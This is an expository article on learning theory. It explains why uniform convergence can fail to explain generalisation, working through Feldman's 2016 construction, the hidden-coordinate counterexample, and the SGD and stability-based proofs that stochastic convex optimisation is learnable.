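# Why uniform convergence can fail to explain generalisation: Feldman's 2016 construction and what followed

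## What uniform convergence promises and how it can fail

In statistical learning theory, uniform convergence holds when the average loss on the training data is close to the expected loss on new data simultaneously for every rule the learner might choose. Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved the earliest result of this kind in the 1930s. After Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis took up the idea around 1970, it became the main way to prove that a learning algorithm generalises, meaning that its performance on the training data carries over to new data.

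Uniform convergence is enough for learning, but it can require far more data than learning does. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, gave the now-standard example, a family of ordinary-looking convex problems. Deep neural networks raised a similar doubt in practice, because they often predict well even when the classical guarantees are too weak to be informative.

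### Risk, empirical risk and two kinds of error

A learner receives a sample S of n examples, each drawn independently from the same unknown distribution D, and must choose from a class H of candidates. In spam filtering, an example is an email with its correct label, and a candidate is a filter. A loss function scores each candidate x on each example, say 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

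The population risk of x, written F(x) or F_D(x), is its expected loss on a fresh example from D. The learner wants to make this small but cannot compute it. It can compute the empirical risk F_S(x), the average loss of x on the n examples in S. The obvious strategy is to output a candidate with the lowest empirical risk, and any algorithm that does so is an empirical risk minimiser, or ERM. Several candidates often tie for the lowest empirical risk. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the rule does not specify how to break ties, so two ERMs can return very different candidates.

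People often confuse two ways to score the output. The generalisation gap is the output's population risk minus its empirical risk. The excess risk is the output's population risk minus the lowest population risk in the class.

Suppose the best spam filter in the class mislabels 10% of all email. One algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same filter, which mislabels 40% of the training emails and 40% of new ones. Its generalisation gap is zero and its excess risk is 30 percentage points. Another algorithm fits the training emails perfectly and mislabels 12% of new ones, for a gap of 12 points and an excess risk of 2. Anyone would prefer the algorithm with the larger gap. The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*, uses the constant algorithm to make the same point: it never overfits, and it may be useless. (Vocabulary varies between papers.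 Feldman's "generalization error" is excess risk in the terms used here.)

For an ERM the two quantities are closely tied. Write x_S for its output and x_D for the candidate with the lowest population risk. Then the excess risk splits exactly into three parts:

F(x_S) − F(x_D) = (F(x_S) − F_S(x_S)) + (F_S(x_S) − F_S(x_D)) + (F_S(x_D) − F(x_D)).

The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second is never positive, because x_S minimises the empirical risk. The third is the sampling error of a single candidate that does not depend on S, which is small once n is moderately large. So an ERM with a large excess risk must have a large generalisation gap. But a large generalisation gap does not imply a large excess risk, as the perfect-fit filter shows.

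### From uniform convergence to ERM

A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size n such that, for every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, |F_S(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for all x in the class at once. The smallest such n is the sample complexity of uniform convergence. Some definitions fix one distribution and let n depend on it. This weaker version becomes important in the debate about deep networks.

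If every gap in the class is at most ε/2, every ERM has excess risk at most ε. The proof takes three lines:

1. F(x_S) ≤ F_S(x_S) + ε/2, because the gap at x_S is at most ε/2.
2. F_S(x_S) ≤ F_S(x_D), because x_S minimises the empirical risk.
3. F_S(x_D) ≤ F(x_D) + ε/2, because the gap at x_D is at most ε/2.

Chaining these inequalities gives F(x_S) ≤ F(x_D) + ε. The argument does not depend on how the ERM breaks ties, how it searches, or what form the loss takes, which is a large part of the method's appeal. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) adds that the algorithm need not minimise exactly. If its empirical risk is within some error of the minimum, the bound on excess risk grows by that error.

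The guarantee is relative to the class, so if even the best candidate is poor, the ERM will be about equally poor. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, describe this as a limit of uniform convergence, which can rule out substantial overfitting but not underfitting, where the error is already high on the training data.

### Why one candidate at a time is not enough

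For any single candidate, named before the data arrive, the empirical risk is just an average of n independent numbers, and averages settle down quickly. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then

P(|F_S(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

This formula can't be applied directly to the learned candidate x_S, because x_S depends on the same sample that is used to score it. If 1,024 fair coins are each tossed ten times, a coin picked in advance has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads every time, but the chance that at least one of the coins does so is about 63%. An ERM chooses the candidate that does best on the sample, which is like picking the coin with the most heads after the tosses.

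Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), illustrates the error with sets of misleading samples. Each candidate has its own set, which contains the samples on which its empirical risk is far from its population risk. Hoeffding's inequality makes each set improbable but doesn't determine which samples are in it. The inequality therefore allows every sample to be misleading about the candidate that the algorithm picks from it. Uniform convergence rules this out by requiring the union of these sets to be improbable.

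With finitely many candidates, this is easy to arrange. The union bound is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Summing Hoeffding's inequality over the class gives

P(some x in H has |F_S(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2|H|·exp(−2nε²),

and the right-hand side is at most δ as soon as

n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

Take a class of 2^20 candidates, a little over a million, with ε = δ = 0.05. The logarithm is about 17.55, the denominator is 0.005, and the answer is about 3,500 examples. A single candidate fixed in advance would need 738. So insuring against a search over a million candidates costs less than five times as much as checking one, and each doubling of the class adds only about 139 examples. (This is for gaps of 0.05. To get an ERM's excess risk down to 0.05, the three-line argument needs gaps of 0.025, which raises the figure to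 about 14,000.)

### From finite classes to a ball

Most classes of interest are infinite, so the formula above, which depends on |H|, does not apply directly. Let the candidates be the points of the unit ball in d dimensions, and suppose each example's loss is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the candidate by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance. Neighbouring candidates then have nearly the same losses, so nearly the same samples give inaccurate estimates for both. The union bound is loose because it counts these samples separately for each candidate.

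The remedy is a cover, a finite set of points such that every point of the ball lies within ε/4 of one of them. If x is within ε/4 of the cover point y, then F(x) and F(y) differ by at most ε/4, and so do F_S(x) and F_S(y). So if F and F_S differ by at most ε/2 at every cover point, they differ by at most ε everywhere on the ball. For ε up to 1, there is a cover with at most (9/ε)^d points.

On the unit ball a 1-Lipschitz loss varies by at most 2, so (after a constant shift, which changes nothing in the optimisation) the losses lie between −1 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality holds with a slightly worse constant. The union bound over the cover then asks for

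n ≥ 8·(d·ln(9/ε) + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

This is of order d/ε² up to a logarithmic factor. The dimension d appears because the number of cover points is exponential in d and the bound takes the logarithm of that number. Combining a finite cover, a union bound and a concentration inequality for each member also works for far more general classes, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) presents the general version. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David get a similar bound from a cruder count. A computer that stores d parameters as 64-bit numbers can represent at most 2^(64d) candidates, so the finite-class formula again gives order d/ε².

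The covering argument never uses convexity. It is natural to guess that convex losses would do better.

### Other ways to measure the size of a class

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures classes of yes/no classifiers by the labellings they can produce. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, intervals have 2, and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have 4. A class with finite VC dimension k produces at most (em/k)^k distinct labellings of m points when m > k. This bound is polynomial in m, whereas the number of possible labellings is 2^m. A union bound over labellings can then replace the one over candidates, and uniform convergence needs on the order of (k + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. The VC dimension often equals the number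 of parameters, but a class built from sine waves can have one parameter and infinite VC dimension. For binary classification, finite VC dimension is also necessary for learning, so a class is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds.

Rademacher complexity also applies to real-valued losses, and it depends on the data. Each of the n examples is given a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the best correlation between any candidate's losses and those signs, averaged over all choices of signs. A class that can match random noise therefore has high complexity. With high probability, every candidate's population risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most twice the complexity plus a term of order 1/√n. For linear functions with a weight vector of length at most 1, on data of length at most 1, the complexity is at most 1/√n in any number of dimensions. Large neural networks, however,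 can be trained by gradient descent to fit random labels. Nagarajan notes that the complexity of the whole class of such networks is then near its maximum and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is no better than the trivial statement that an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Stochastic convex optimisation

Feldman's construction is a problem in stochastic convex optimisation (SCO). The candidates are the points of a convex set, here the unit ball in d dimensions. Each example is a convex, 1-Lipschitz loss function f on that ball, and F(x) is the expected value of f(x) when f is drawn from D. A typical case is regression with absolute error, where each example consists of a vector a of length at most 1 and a number b, which define the loss f(x) = |⟨a, x⟩ − b|.

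A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, so a method that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a worse one. The Lipschitz constant limits how steep the function is. Convex functions may have corners, where no gradient exists and a subgradient is used instead. A subgradient is the slope of any flat surface that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it. For |x| at zero, every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. A 1-Lipschitz convex function has subgradients of length at most 1 inside the ball.

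Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) solves this problem with one pass over the data. It starts at the centre of the ball. For each example in turn, it takes a step of size η against a subgradient v of that example's loss, then moves back to the nearest point of the ball if the step has left it. It outputs the average of the points visited. A step from x changes the squared distance to x_D by at most −2η⟨v, x − x_D⟩ + η², where the angle brackets denote the inner product. This squared distance starts at no more than 1 and cannot become negative, so the n inner products sum to at most 1/(2η) + ηn/2, which equals √n when η = 1/√n. SGD uses each example only once, so v is on average a subgradient of F, and convexity makes the expected inner product at least the expected excess risk of x. Dividing by n gives an expected excess risk of at most 1/√n.

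About 1/ε² examples are therefore enough on average, in any dimension. At ε = 0.05 that is 400 examples, whereas the covering bound for uniform convergence, with the same ε and δ and d = 1,000, requires roughly 16.6 million. Some of that difference comes from generous constants and from comparing an average with a high-probability guarantee, but neither explains the factor of d. The proof for SGD also never compares F_S with F.

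### Three different failures

A gap like this invites the summary that "uniform convergence fails", which can mean at least three things of quite different strength.

Uniform convergence can fail by needing more data than learning does. This happens in stochastic convex optimisation (SCO), where Feldman proved that uniform convergence requires order d/ε² examples in the worst case. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) compares an error of 1/√n for SGD with at least order √(d/n) for uniform convergence. Taken alone, Feldman's lower bound shows only that some point in the ball has an empirical risk far from its true risk, and perhaps no sensible algorithm would output that point.

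A stronger claim is that some ERM fails on a problem that another algorithm solves. This requires the misleading point to minimise the empirical risk, so that an ERM could return it. By the three-line argument, if an ERM fails then uniform convergence fails too, but the converse does not hold. Feldman proved this stronger claim as well, though it does not apply to every ERM. On the same problem, another ERM, which always returns the centre of the ball, succeeds.

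The third meaning involves a narrower form of uniform convergence. If the whole class is too big, one can require uniform convergence only over the candidates that a given algorithm outputs on typical samples from a given distribution. For example, if SGD on some image dataset nearly always finds weight matrices below a certain norm, the bound can leave out networks above that norm. This is algorithm-dependent uniform convergence, and much of the work on deep networks has pursued it. Nagarajan argues that in some settings even this gives a vacuous bound, although the algorithm generalises well. This can happen because the restricted set must still contain the algorithm's outputs on other typical samples, and one of those may have high error on the sample at hand but low error on the distribution as a whole.

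Only the failing ERM is a case of bad learning. When uniform convergence needs too much data, or gives a vacuous bound over an algorithm's own outputs, the proof method fails, but the algorithm may still learn well.

For the same reason, a loose upper bound is not itself evidence of overfitting. A classical bound on the generalisation gap grows like √(p/n), where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. For a network with ten million weights and 50,000 training images, this is about 14, ignoring constants, although the gap cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore compatible with a true gap of 0.9 or zero. Showing that the network overfits would require a lower bound on the gap or a measurement on held-out data. By the earlier calculation, 738 fresh examples are enough to estimate the error rate of one fixed model to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

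Held-out data gives bounds that are much tighter and easier to obtain than those derived from the training data alone. But Nagarajan argues that a held-out score certifies that a model generalises without explaining how the learner achieved this using only the training data. A bound that is numerically too large may still help explain generalisation if it changes as the real gap does, for instance by growing when the labels get noisier. On this view, getting the dependence on the number of training examples wrong is a more serious flaw than being too large.

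## From 1971 to 2010: learnable problems without uniform convergence

For decades, learning theorists had a good reason to regard uniform convergence as the explanation of learning. In binary classification, no algorithm can learn a class that lacks it. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class of yes/no classifiers with finite VC dimension has uniform convergence. Blumer and colleagues (1989) connected their work to the formal definition of learning that Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1984. The outcome was a theorem that three properties of a class always occur together:

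1. Its VC dimension is finite.
2. It has uniform convergence.
3. Some algorithm learns it. That is, for every ε and δ there is a sample size, the same for all distributions, at which the algorithm's excess risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first property implies the second by a union bound over labellings, and the second implies the third by the three-line argument about ERMs. Proving that the third implies the first requires a new argument, which depends on a special feature of classification.

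Suppose the VC dimension is infinite, and take any algorithm that uses n examples. The class shatters some set of 2n points. Let D be uniform on those points, and fix the label of each by tossing a fair coin before any data arrive. The sample contains at most n of the points. Its labels give no information about the labels of the other points, so the algorithm gets each of those wrong with probability 1/2. They carry at least half the probability, so the expected error is at least 1/4. This is an average over the coin tosses, so at least one labelling gives an expected error of 1/4 or more. Because the class shatters the set, one of its members has exactly that labelling and makes no errors. The algorithm therefore fails at sample size n, and n was arbitrary. Ebtekar and colleagues state the underlying counting fact that, among all the labellings that agree with the observed data, each possible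 label occurs equally often at any unobserved point.

The same 2n points also rule out uniform convergence. For any sample, some member of the class agrees with every label in the sample and disagrees with the true label at every other point, so its empirical risk is 0 and its population risk is at least 1/2. A learner can't safely exclude this member, because it would be correct under another labelling that produces the same sample. So in classification, the members that prevent uniform convergence also make learning impossible.

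The theorem also has a quantitative form, which Daniely, Sabato and colleagues quote in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM Principle* (2015). For VC dimension k, the best possible algorithm and the worst possible ERM both need on the order of (k + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, so any ERM is close to optimal. Noga Alon and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for regression in 1997, using a version of the VC dimension suited to real-valued functions.

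Vapnik wanted a result of this kind for what he called the general setting of learning, which allows any candidates and any loss function and so includes clustering, density estimation and stochastic convex optimisation. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) describes the obstacle he met. If a class is too complex for uniform convergence, adding one candidate whose loss is lower than every other candidate's on every possible example makes the problem learnable, because every ERM then picks that candidate. Uniform convergence still fails for the rest of the class. Vapnik considered such cases trivial and excluded them with a stricter requirement. For every threshold c, the lowest empirical risk among candidates whose population risk is at least c must converge to the lowest population risk among them. He proved that this "strict consistency"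 is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, in which no candidate's population risk is much above its empirical risk. According to Daniely and colleagues, researchers widely believed from the 1970s on that, trivial cases aside, every learnable problem has uniform convergence and every ERM solves it.

### An early exception with infinitely many labels

Natarajan (1989), in *On Learning Sets and Functions*, extended the VC theorem from yes/no classifiers to functions with arbitrary values, and obtained a sufficient condition for learnability and a different, necessary one. The sufficient condition replaces each function h by the yes/no question "is y equal to h(x)?" and requires the resulting class to have finite VC dimension. This dimension is now called the graph dimension of the original class, and uniform convergence requires it to be finite. The necessary condition is that a smaller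 number, now called the Natarajan dimension, is finite. An earlier paper by Natarajan and Tadepalli had claimed to close the gap between the two conditions, but its proof was incorrect. Natarajan then found a learnable class whose graph dimension is infinite.

Daniely and colleagues later gave an example that is easy to check. It has one candidate function h_A for each subset A of a set of points, where A is either finite or leaves out only finitely many points. The function h_A labels every point inside A with the name of A, and every point outside A with a star. If the true labels come from some h_A, a single example from inside A is enough to identify the entire function.

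A good ERM returns h_A if the label A appears in the sample, and otherwise returns the candidate that labels every point with a star. Its error exceeds ε only if A has probability above ε and none of the n examples falls in A, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn). So ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.05 that is 60, regardless of the number of points. When the sample contains only stars, a bad ERM returns h_A with A equal to everything outside the sample, which also fits the data perfectly. If every true label is a star and there are a million equally likely points, then after 60 examples the bad ERM is wrong on at least 99.994% of them.

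With a finite number k of labels, the graph dimension exceeds the Natarajan dimension by at most a factor of order log k, so multiclass problems can be learnable without uniform convergence only when there are infinitely many labels. According to *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning*, Natarajan's question of what characterises multiclass learnability stayed open until 2022, when Brukhim and colleagues answered it using combinatorial structures called pseudo-cubes.

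### Losses that hide coordinates

The next counterexample came from a much more familiar kind of problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, a conference paper of 2009, assumed only that the losses are convex and Lipschitz and that the candidates form a bounded convex set. Their candidates are the points x of the unit ball in d dimensions. Each example consists of a centre c in the ball and a mask α, which is a list of d zeros and ones. (The original allows any values between 0 and 1.) The loss is

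f(x) = ‖α ∗ (x − c)‖,

where ∗ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. One can think of this as looking for the middle of a cloud of points when some coordinates of each observation are missing. The loss is convex because it is the length of a vector that depends linearly on x, apart from a constant shift. It is 1-Lipschitz because setting coordinates to zero never makes a vector longer.

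Suppose the centre c is always the origin and a fair coin decides each entry of each mask independently. The loss of x is the length of x after the mask deletes about half of x's coordinates. The origin has zero loss on every example, so its population risk is 0 and it is the best candidate.

If two examples in four dimensions have masks (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), the fourth coordinate affects neither loss. The point (0, 0, 0, 1) therefore has zero loss on both examples, as the origin does.

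In general, n masks all hide a given coordinate with probability 2^(−n). In dimension d = 2^n, the probability that they hide no coordinate throughout is (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^n), which is less than 1/e. So with probability above 0.63 there is a coordinate j that no example reveals. (The 1,024 coins of the previous section are the case n = 10.) Let e_j be the point at distance 1 from the origin along that coordinate. Then

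F_S(e_j) = 0 and F(e_j) = 1/2,

because a fresh mask reveals coordinate j half of the time. Losses can't be negative, so e_j minimises the empirical risk. An ERM may return it, and its excess risk is then 1/2.

In a Hilbert space with infinitely many coordinates, the same construction no longer depends on n. With probability 1, a finite sample leaves some coordinate hidden, so the gap stays at 1/2 for every sample size.

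The misleading candidate e_j differs from the misleading classifiers above, where the learner had no way to hedge because a classifier that was wrong on all unseen points could have been the truth. For e_j to be the truth, the data would have to be compatible with a distribution under which moving along coordinate j matters. But if none of the n masks reveals coordinate j, that coordinate probably matters in at most a few of every n examples, so a learner that leaves it at zero loses very little. The ERM that returns e_j errs by making a large move that the data do not support.

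The example does not contradict the equivalence theorem for classification, because it has no labels to predict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also explain why convex prediction problems had not shown the same behaviour. Typical losses are convex in x for both positive and negative labels only if the prediction is both convex and concave in x, and therefore linear. Uniform convergence holds for linear prediction with bounded data, at a rate of 1/√n in any dimension.

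### Making the bad minimiser unique

So far the failure depends on a bad choice among ties. The origin also minimises the empirical risk, and an ERM that prefers short vectors would return it. To remove this way out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to every loss:

f̃(x) = ‖α ∗ x‖ + 0.01·Σ_j 2^(−j)·(x_j − 1)².

The new term pulls each coordinate weakly towards 1, and the pull weakens as j grows. The losses are still convex, with a Lipschitz constant of about 1.02. The new term is strictly convex, meaning its graph contains no straight segments, so the empirical risk now has exactly one minimiser, x̂.

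This minimiser x̂ must have length 1, so it lies on the surface of the ball. Some coordinate j is hidden in every example. If x̂ had length below 1, x̂_j would also be below 1. Moving x̂_j slightly towards 1 would then leave the first part of every loss in the sample unchanged, lower the second part, and keep the point inside the ball. This would reduce the empirical risk, which is impossible at a minimiser.

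A point of length 1 has high population risk. Since √t ≥ t for t between 0 and 1,

F(x̂) ≥ E[√(Σ_j α_j·x̂_j²)] ≥ E[Σ_j α_j·x̂_j²] = ½‖x̂‖² = 1/2.

The origin has a population risk of at most 0.01. The only exact ERM therefore has an excess risk of at least 0.49 whenever a coordinate is hidden throughout the sample, which always happens in infinite dimensions.

The result depends on exact minimisation. The origin's empirical risk is also at most 0.01, so an approximate ERM with a tolerance of 0.01 can return the origin and do well. The modification shows that minimising the training loss completely can fail even when ties are broken sensibly.

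### A lower bound of log d

For finite d, the construction shows that some ERM fails whenever d is at least 2^n, so guaranteeing that every ERM succeeds requires more than log₂ d examples. Feldman points out that this lower bound follows immediately from the 2009 analysis, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not state it. The best known upper bound, from the covering argument, was about d/ε².

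The two bounds are far apart. In a million dimensions, the construction shows that 19 examples are too few to guarantee an excess risk below 1/2, while the covering bound requires about 460 million. A learner with 50,000 examples would be sure to face this particular failure only in about 2^50,000 dimensions, so someone who trains models of realistic size could reasonably have treated the example as a curiosity of infinite-dimensional spaces.

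The lower bound is logarithmic in d because there is only one bad candidate per coordinate axis. Each survives n examples with probability 2^(−n), so d must be about 2^n before one is likely to survive. Feldman's 2016 construction uses exponentially many directions in d dimensions, which raises the lower bound to order d. In some related settings, a bound of log d shows no gap between uniform convergence and learning. For example, Feldman notes that even the best algorithm needs about (log d)/ε² examples if the candidates lie in a ball defined by the sum of absolute coordinates and no partial derivative of the loss exceeds 1.

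### Why one pass of SGD succeeds

Stochastic convex optimisation is nevertheless learnable in any dimension, as the SGD guarantee in the previous section shows. The proof of that guarantee combines a result that holds for any sequence of losses with a simple argument that uses independence.

The first part comes from online convex optimisation, a game in which a player picks a point x_i, then an opponent reveals a convex loss f_i, and so on for n rounds. The regret is the player's average loss minus the average loss of the best fixed point in hindsight. Martin Zinkevich showed in 2003 that gradient steps keep it small. The proof is the same distance argument as for SGD. It bounds the sum of the inner products ⟨v_i, x_i − u⟩ for any fixed point u in the ball, where v_i is the subgradient used in round i, and by convexity each of them is at least f_i(x_i) − f_i(u). If the ball has radius B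 and the losses are L-Lipschitz, steps of size B/(L√n) therefore give

(1/n)·Σ_i f_i(x_i) − (1/n)·Σ_i f_i(u) ≤ BL/√n.

No probability has entered yet, and the bound holds even if the opponent chooses the losses to do as much harm as possible.

Now suppose the losses are independent draws from D and u is x_D, the best candidate. Each point x_i depends only on f_1, …, f_{i−1}, so it is independent of f_i, and f_i(x_i) has the same expected value as F(x_i). The regret bound therefore implies that the average of the points, which SGD outputs, has expected excess risk at most BL/√n. This is the familiar 1/√n when B = L = 1.

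The guarantee also holds with high probability. The errors F(x_i) − f_i(x_i) form a martingale difference sequence, meaning each has mean zero given everything before it. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sequences. On the unit ball, it bounds the excess risk by (1 + √(8·ln(1/δ)))/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, about 14,000 examples suffice in any dimension.

The argument uses each example to test a point chosen without it. But the guarantee covers only one particular output, not other points with low empirical risk.

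On the hidden-coordinate problem, SGD avoids e_j because every subgradient of ‖α ∗ (x − c)‖ is zero on the coordinates that α hides. If no example reveals coordinate j, no step changes it, and it keeps its starting value of zero.

### Uniform stability and the squared-norm penalty

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a small change to empirical risk minimisation is enough for learning here, so the learner need not go through the data one example at a time. Their proof relies on stability. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing any single training example, in any sample, changes the output's loss on any point by at most β.

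Stability had already explained learning in at least one case where uniform convergence could not. In 1978 Rogers and Wagner used a related idea to bound the error of nearest-neighbour rules, which predict from the closest training points and effectively have a class of unbounded complexity. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2001) stressed that stability bounds depend on how an algorithm searches its class, and so can apply even when the VC dimension is infinite. Their *Stability and Generalization* (2002) developed the theory and applied it to regularised algorithms, which add a penalty to the training loss.

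Let x̂ be the minimiser, over the ball of radius B, of the penalised empirical risk

G_S(x) = F_S(x) + (λ/2)·‖x‖².

The penalty makes G_S strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as (λ/2)‖x‖². Any point x in the ball therefore satisfies G_S(x) ≥ G_S(x̂) + (λ/2)‖x − x̂‖². The proof that x̂ is a good solution has three steps.

**The output is stable.** Replace the example f_i by f_i′ to get a new sample S′ with minimiser x̂′, and let r be the distance between x̂ and x̂′. Strong convexity, applied once to each sample, gives

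G_S(x̂′) − G_S(x̂) ≥ (λ/2)·r² and G_{S′}(x̂) − G_{S′}(x̂′) ≥ (λ/2)·r².

Add the two inequalities. The penalties cancel, and so do the n − 1 examples that the samples share, which leaves

λr² ≤ (1/n)·[f_i(x̂′) − f_i(x̂) + f_i′(x̂) − f_i′(x̂′)] ≤ 2Lr/n.

So r ≤ 2L/(λn), and the loss on any point changes by at most β = 2L²/(λn). (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply strong convexity to only one of the samples and get 4L²/(λn).)

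**A stable output has a small generalisation gap on average.** Suppose f_i′ is a fresh draw from D. Then x̂′ is the output of training without f_i, so f_i is independent of x̂′, and the expected value of f_i(x̂′) equals the expected population risk of x̂. The expected value of f_i(x̂), averaged over i, is the expected empirical risk of x̂. By stability, these two expectations differ by at most β, so E[F(x̂) − F_S(x̂)] ≤ β.

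**The penalty raises the empirical risk only slightly.** Since x̂ minimises G_S, its empirical risk is at most F_S(x_D) + (λ/2)‖x_D‖². The expectation of this bound is at most F(x_D) + λB²/2.

Together these steps give

E[F(x̂)] − F(x_D) ≤ 2L²/(λn) + λB²/2.

A larger λ makes the output more stable but pulls it further from the best candidate. The sum is smallest at λ = 2L/(B√n), where it equals 2BL/√n. For B = L = 1 and ε = 0.05, about 1,600 examples are enough on average, with λ = 0.05. That is four times as many as the SGD bound requires, and neither number depends on the dimension.

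The high-probability version in the 2009 paper is weaker because it uses Markov's inequality, which makes the required sample size grow like 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). For ε = δ = 0.05, the required sample size is about 128,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suspected that the true dependence was logarithmic. They pointed out that a generic method for boosting confidence already achieves this, though the resulting learner no longer simply outputs x̂.

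The penalty also fixes the version of the construction with a unique bad minimiser. In that version, a hidden coordinate could take a large value because only the tiny added term affected it. With λ = 0.05, hidden coordinate j of the penalised minimiser is less than 0.4·2^(−j), which is negligible except for the first few coordinates.

### Why the penalty works

Restricting the hidden-coordinate problem to a ball of radius r, however small, does not produce uniform convergence. The point at distance r along a hidden coordinate still has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of r/2, and in infinite dimensions this remains true however much data there is. The usual explanation of a norm penalty therefore fails here, because it assumes that the penalty keeps the learner inside a smaller and simpler class over which uniform convergence holds.

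A fixed constraint cannot replace the penalty either. If the centre c is always the origin, every ERM on the smaller ball succeeds only if r shrinks to zero. If c is always the point e_1, r must be close to 1, since otherwise the ball contains no good candidate. No single radius works for both distributions, whereas the rule λ = 2L/(B√n) works for every distribution. With the penalty, the output can lie anywhere in the whole ball, but it moves away from the origin only as far as the data justify.

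In a variation of the example, ERM succeeds even though uniform convergence fails. The penalty becomes part of the loss, so that every example has the loss ‖α ∗ x‖ + (λ/2)‖x‖². Plain ERM is then stable by the argument above, and its excess risk goes to zero. But at distance t along a hidden coordinate, the gap between population and empirical risk is still t/2, so uniform convergence fails at every sample size in infinite dimensions. It fails even among nearly optimal candidates, because for λ < 1 the point at t = ε has an excess risk below ε and a gap of ε/2. Restricting attention to the neighbourhood of the best solution therefore doesn't restore uniform convergence, although that step had worked in essentially all the earlier results that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew of.

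In practice, this means an optimiser must minimise the empirical risk more precisely. Under uniform convergence, stopping within ε of the lowest empirical risk adds at most ε to the bound on the excess risk. Here the point at t = √(2ε/λ) along a hidden coordinate is within ε of the lowest empirical risk, but its excess risk is √(ε/(2λ)) + ε. With λ = 0.05, an optimiser must come within roughly 0.00025 of the lowest empirical risk to guarantee an excess risk of at most about 0.05.

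This example does not contradict Vapnik's theorem that strict consistency of ERM is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, because the ERM here is consistent but not strictly so. If we set λ = 1/2 and discard all candidates with a population risk below 0.1, the remaining candidates include the point at t = 0.2 along a hidden coordinate, whose empirical risk is only 0.01. Strict consistency would require the lowest empirical risk among these candidates to approach a value of at least 0.1. Ordinary consistency requires only that the ERM not choose this point, and it doesn't, because 0.01 is above the optimum of 0. Vapnik's definition was meant to exclude problems with one dominant candidate, but it also excludes this one, even though the best candidate here depends on an unknown distribution once the centres c are allowed to vary.

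### Stability as a characterisation of learnability

In the 2010 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues characterise learnability by stability instead of uniform convergence. They prove that a problem in Vapnik's general setting, with bounded losses, is learnable if and only if it has a learning rule that is both an asymptotic ERM and stable. An asymptotic ERM is a rule whose empirical risk approaches the minimum as n grows, on average and for every distribution. Stability here is slightly weaker than before. It requires that if one replaces each of the n examples in turn, the change in loss on any point, averaged over the n replacements, goes to zero as n grows.

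One direction is the argument for penalised ERM again. Stability makes the generalisation gap small, and a nearly minimal empirical risk does the rest.

The other direction turns any rule that learns the problem into a stable one. Given n examples, the new rule runs the original on only the first √n. With 10,000 examples, it uses 100. Replacing any of the other 9,900 changes nothing, so the average change in loss from replacing one example is at most 1% of the largest possible change. The new rule still learns, though more slowly, and its generalisation gap is small because the 9,900 unused examples act as a test set.

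We still have to show that the stable rule's empirical risk is close to the minimum, and this step uses the requirement that learning work for every distribution. We can treat the sample S as a distribution, uniform over its n examples, and run the original rule on a few random draws from it. The rule must do well on this distribution too, so its output nearly minimises F_S. But a few draws from a large sample are unlikely to repeat an example, so they also look like fresh draws from D, and the same output nearly minimises F. The lowest empirical risk must therefore be close to the lowest population risk. The stable rule has nearly minimal population risk and a small gap between its empirical and population risks, so its empirical risk is nearly minimal too.

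The theorem is about what is possible in principle, and its rates are poor. The bound on how closely the new rule minimises the empirical risk depends on how well the original rule does with the fourth root of n examples, which is about 32 for a sample of one million. The theorem also doesn't identify a good rule in advance. It shows only that every learnable problem has a good rule among those that approximately minimise the empirical risk, and the hidden-coordinate example shows that other such rules can fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also allow randomised rules, which yields a single algorithm that learns every learnable problem, but they call it highly impractical.

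A successful learner need not be stable either. Suppose the examples are numbers between 0 and 1, the candidates are finite sets of such numbers, and a candidate's loss is 1 if it contains the example and 0 otherwise. The empty set is always optimal. Suppose also that the learner returns its training sample, or the empty set if any number occurs twice in the sample. On a continuous distribution, repeats have probability zero, so the learner returns the sample. Its empirical risk is then 1, the worst possible, but its population risk is 0, because a fresh number almost surely lies outside any finite set. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this learner succeeds on discrete distributions too. It therefore learns the problem without being stable, without a small difference between empirical and population risk, and without minimising the empirical risk even approximately. They also show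 that, for learnable problems, any two of three properties imply the third: a vanishing excess risk, a vanishing difference between the two risks, and a nearly minimal empirical risk.

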